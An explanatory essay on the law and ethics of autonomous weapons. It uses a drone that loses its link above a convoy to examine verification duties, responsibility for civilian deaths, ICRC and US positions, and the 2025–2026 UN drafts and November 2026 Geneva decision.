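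Now suppose that 20 minutes after launch, an observer near the road reports that families have boarded the buses. The commander knows that the attack would be unlawful but cannot recall the aircraft. Under the customary rule, the staff must try everything feasible to cancel the attack, such as sending the order through a relay aircraft. If nothing works, they may have met that duty even though the attack goes ahead. Scrutiny should fall instead on the earlier decision to launch without a way to cancel, or at least a short time limit on the aircraft's permission to attack. If nobody had been watching the road, the families' presence would not have become apparent, so the duty to cancel would not have protected them.

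### What the software can verify for the commander

A machine can take over some of Sari's four steps. His example of a narrow delegation is Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars. People decide beforehand that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the weapon does most of the other three steps. This works fairly well because Harpy detects the feature that puts an object in the approved category, although it cannot detect what is beside the radar.

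A bus has no comparable feature. Whether it is a lawful target depends on its passengers, but the software in the example checks only its shape and position. Better recognition would make it more certain that the aircraft had found the same bus, but would not show who was inside.

Sari's other example is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. He imagines a version that searches an area for several types of military vehicle, ranks those it finds and divides its attack among them. People still decide which types it may attack and how certain a match must be, but the machine does more of the verification because it chooses among individual objects and must track them.

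According to Sari, the ICRC holds that people must complete verification before they launch such a weapon and may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. It is hard to see how anyone could verify a particular launcher before it has been found. Yet the ICRC also accepts, within limits, some weapons that search for military objects. Sari's division of work between people and machines resolves part of this conflict. People can make the legal decision about a category of target in advance, but verification isn't complete until the machine has identified a real object as belonging to that category. If the machine can't do this reliably, the commander shouldn't delegate the task to it.

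### Who is responsible for the deaths on the buses?

In *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be wrong to use weapons that make their own decisions to kill, because nobody could fairly be held responsible for their mistakes. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
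2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the risks, or if the machine came to act in ways they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine chose its targets for itself, since the orders did not determine whom it would attack.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such machines.

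Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control fully but lack the understanding to bear full responsibility.

The usual reply is that commanders can still be held responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, officers answer for their troops' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This applies even though officers don't directly control everything their soldiers do. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that a human still decides to send an autonomous weapon into battle and can be held accountable for that decision.

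Human Rights Watch answered in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap* that the doctrine fits machines badly, because it presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and software can't have criminal intent. That is a good objection to using the doctrine unchanged, but it doesn't answer Schmitt's point about the commander's own decision. An officer who knows that buses on this road often change passengers within the hour, and launches the aircraft anyway with no time limit, has made a reckless choice whether or not the aircraft counts as a subordinate.

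In a harder version of the case, the officer has excellent information that the soldiers will stay on board for three hours, but the enemy changes its plan. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same would be true if an artillery shell had hit the buses. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that deaths that are nobody's fault can be tolerable if the people who design, approve and use a weapon keep the risk low enough. That seems a better standard than Sparrow's, which would be hard for any weapon to meet in every case.

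Sparrow's argument is strongest against machines whose choices nobody can predict. The aircraft in the convoy example was predictable, because it did exactly what its programmers and commander intended. Recognition networks fall in between. Engineers know that a network will make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but not which truck it will mistake for a launcher. A commander can fairly be held responsible for taking a known risk, even without knowing who would be harmed.

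In practice, a careless commander may escape punishment, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent to convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians. The commander's state can still owe compensation. Investigators may struggle to find out what happened, especially if the aircraft destroyed its records when it exploded. During the Geneva talks, one delegation argued that human control is needed partly to determine who is legally responsible for a violation, according to a United Nations transcript.

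### The case for regulation and the case for the technology

In 2021 the ICRC called on governments to adopt new binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people, or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. People cannot do this while an aircraft's link is down, though an automatic shutdown would serve part of the same purpose.

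The ICRC still wants the ban on attacking people. In an August 2026 paper, it argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, whether by hitting civilians or wounded and surrendering soldiers. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The trucks in the convoy would probably qualify, but the buses would not, even while they carried soldiers. This rule would prohibit some attacks that are otherwise lawful, but following it wouldn't depend on seeing the passengers.

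The United States argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, on the humanitarian benefits of emerging weapons technology, that autonomy could help protect civilians and that states should not stigmatise or ban it. The paper listed five benefits:

- Weapons can destroy or deactivate themselves if they miss their purpose.
- Software can make commanders more aware of where civilians are.
- It can improve estimates of an attack's effects.
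- Automated identification and guidance can make attacks more accurate.
- Uncrewed systems can reduce the need to fire at once in self-defence.

Awareness of civilians and better estimates mostly help people at a headquarters, so they lose much of their value in flight once the link fails. Self-deactivation still works on a cut-off aircraft. The aircraft can also still hold fire because it has no crew to protect, but this supports letting it wait or leave rather than attack. Only more accurate targeting supports an attack without a link, and recognition software performs poorly in unfamiliar conditions, which weakens that claim.

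Human Rights Watch has campaigned for a treaty since 2012. In a September statement on the UN text, the group called for keeping both the assurances that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters and the ability to deactivate the weapon (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

### What the UN draft required, and what negotiators took out

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on what it called a set of elements for a future instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

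The drafts by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) contained several safeguards that matter for a cut-off aircraft. The table lists those in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December of that year. It also shows what became of them in the September report, based on the ICRC's paper and an account in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026).

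| Safeguard in the December 2025 draft | Fate by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires | Removed |
| Limits on types of target, duration and area | Apparently kept in some form |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Removed |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Removed, according to 한겨레21 |
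| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Apparently kept in some form |
| Restriction to military objects | Gone by July, according to the ICRC |

한겨레21's list of deletions does not include the limits on duration and area or the provision on deactivation, so these were probably kept, though perhaps reworded.

The ban on unpredictable effects would have mattered most in the convoy example, because the commander could not anticipate who would be on the buses. Israel argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require an attacker to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States called the ban redundant because another clause already required compliance with international law. Austria replied that the ban had been in the text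 for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law.

Israel's argument resembles the lenient reading of "feasible", because both judge the commander mainly by the information available before the attack. Even with the clause removed, an indiscriminate attack is still unlawful under the existing prohibition. But the clause would have made it harder for a state that adopted it to argue that a lost link excused the result.

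The negotiators also disagreed about predictability. A June draft required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what their autonomous weapons did. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that it wasn't asking for absolute predictability, only for systems to be predictable. None of the four terms appears in the final report.

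### When can a human exercise control?

Pakistan had earlier proposed a distinction between judgement and control. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the civilian harm would be excessive. Control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping the attack. People can make the judgement before launching an aircraft, but once it is cut off, their only control is the limits they have already set.

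The UN text left open whether that is enough. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair had asked whether people could exercise this less directly in some situations, for instance before the system selected and engaged a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

Delegations later argued over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". Supporters of the first version worried that the second might allow control by a machine. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" to apply to both judgement and control. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day of the talks that the reference to "control and human judgment" in the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. Türkiye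 also said that accepting the text did not mean accepting all of it as customary law.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, explains that the group's definition of an autonomous weapon covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without human intervention. The chair confirmed that the definition depends on what the system can do, not its intended purpose. An uncrewed wingman whose software could attack alone might therefore count as autonomous even if its pilot approved every shot.

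The definition makes an exception where people have determined a specific target or group of targets. The chair said that a particular formation the attackers had identified would qualify, for example, but a category from which the machine picks individual objects would not. This exception is similar to the Pentagon's idea of a specific target group, and leaves the same difficulty when the formation scatters.

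### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said the September report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was good enough to start negotiating from. The next step was a review conference of the treaty's members in November.

Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, with 15 days of talks a year for two years. Seven countries had wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, which Løvold takes as evidence of broad support for international controls.

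The conference ran into overtime and ended in the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. Its members agreed to develop an international instrument over the next two years. They chose the word "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report. They will draft the instrument before deciding whether it will be binding.

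JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the compromise mainly to American and Russian opposition. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing".

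The decision is a modest advance because governments have agreed to write rules. But adopting a binding protocol would still require consensus, so either the United States or Russia could block it. Even if adopted, it would bind only the states that joined.

### What a cut-off aircraft could still do

Under rules like those in the drafts, an aircraft that lost its link could still fly home, watch in silence, jam a radar or attack a bridge that people had chosen before take-off. An aircraft that could attack only targets people had specifically chosen would not count as an autonomous weapon under the group's definition. In that case, the new rules would give the families on the buses no extra protection, because the commander had chosen that particular convoy. The families would depend on the existing duties to verify the target and to presume civilian status when in doubt.

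The aircraft could probably also hunt for missile launchers. Its commander would have to limit the type of target, the time and the area, and would remain responsible for complying with the law. But the December draft did not clearly require a working link to its controllers. Because of the words "and/or", an aircraft that nobody could switch off by radio could still comply if it deactivated itself when its time ran out. The draft also no longer limited the number of engagements, so the aircraft could attack as many launchers as it had weapons for.

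It is less clear whether the text lets an aircraft fire back. Türkiye said it understood the text to permit autonomous self-protection within parameters that a human has authorised, but one state's interpretation does not bind the others. Letting an aircraft attack anything that seemed hostile, anywhere it flew, would be very hard to reconcile with limits on targets and area.

The ICRC's proposed additions would further limit what the aircraft could search for. It could still search for a missile launcher, because a launcher is military by nature, but not for soldiers or buses carrying them.
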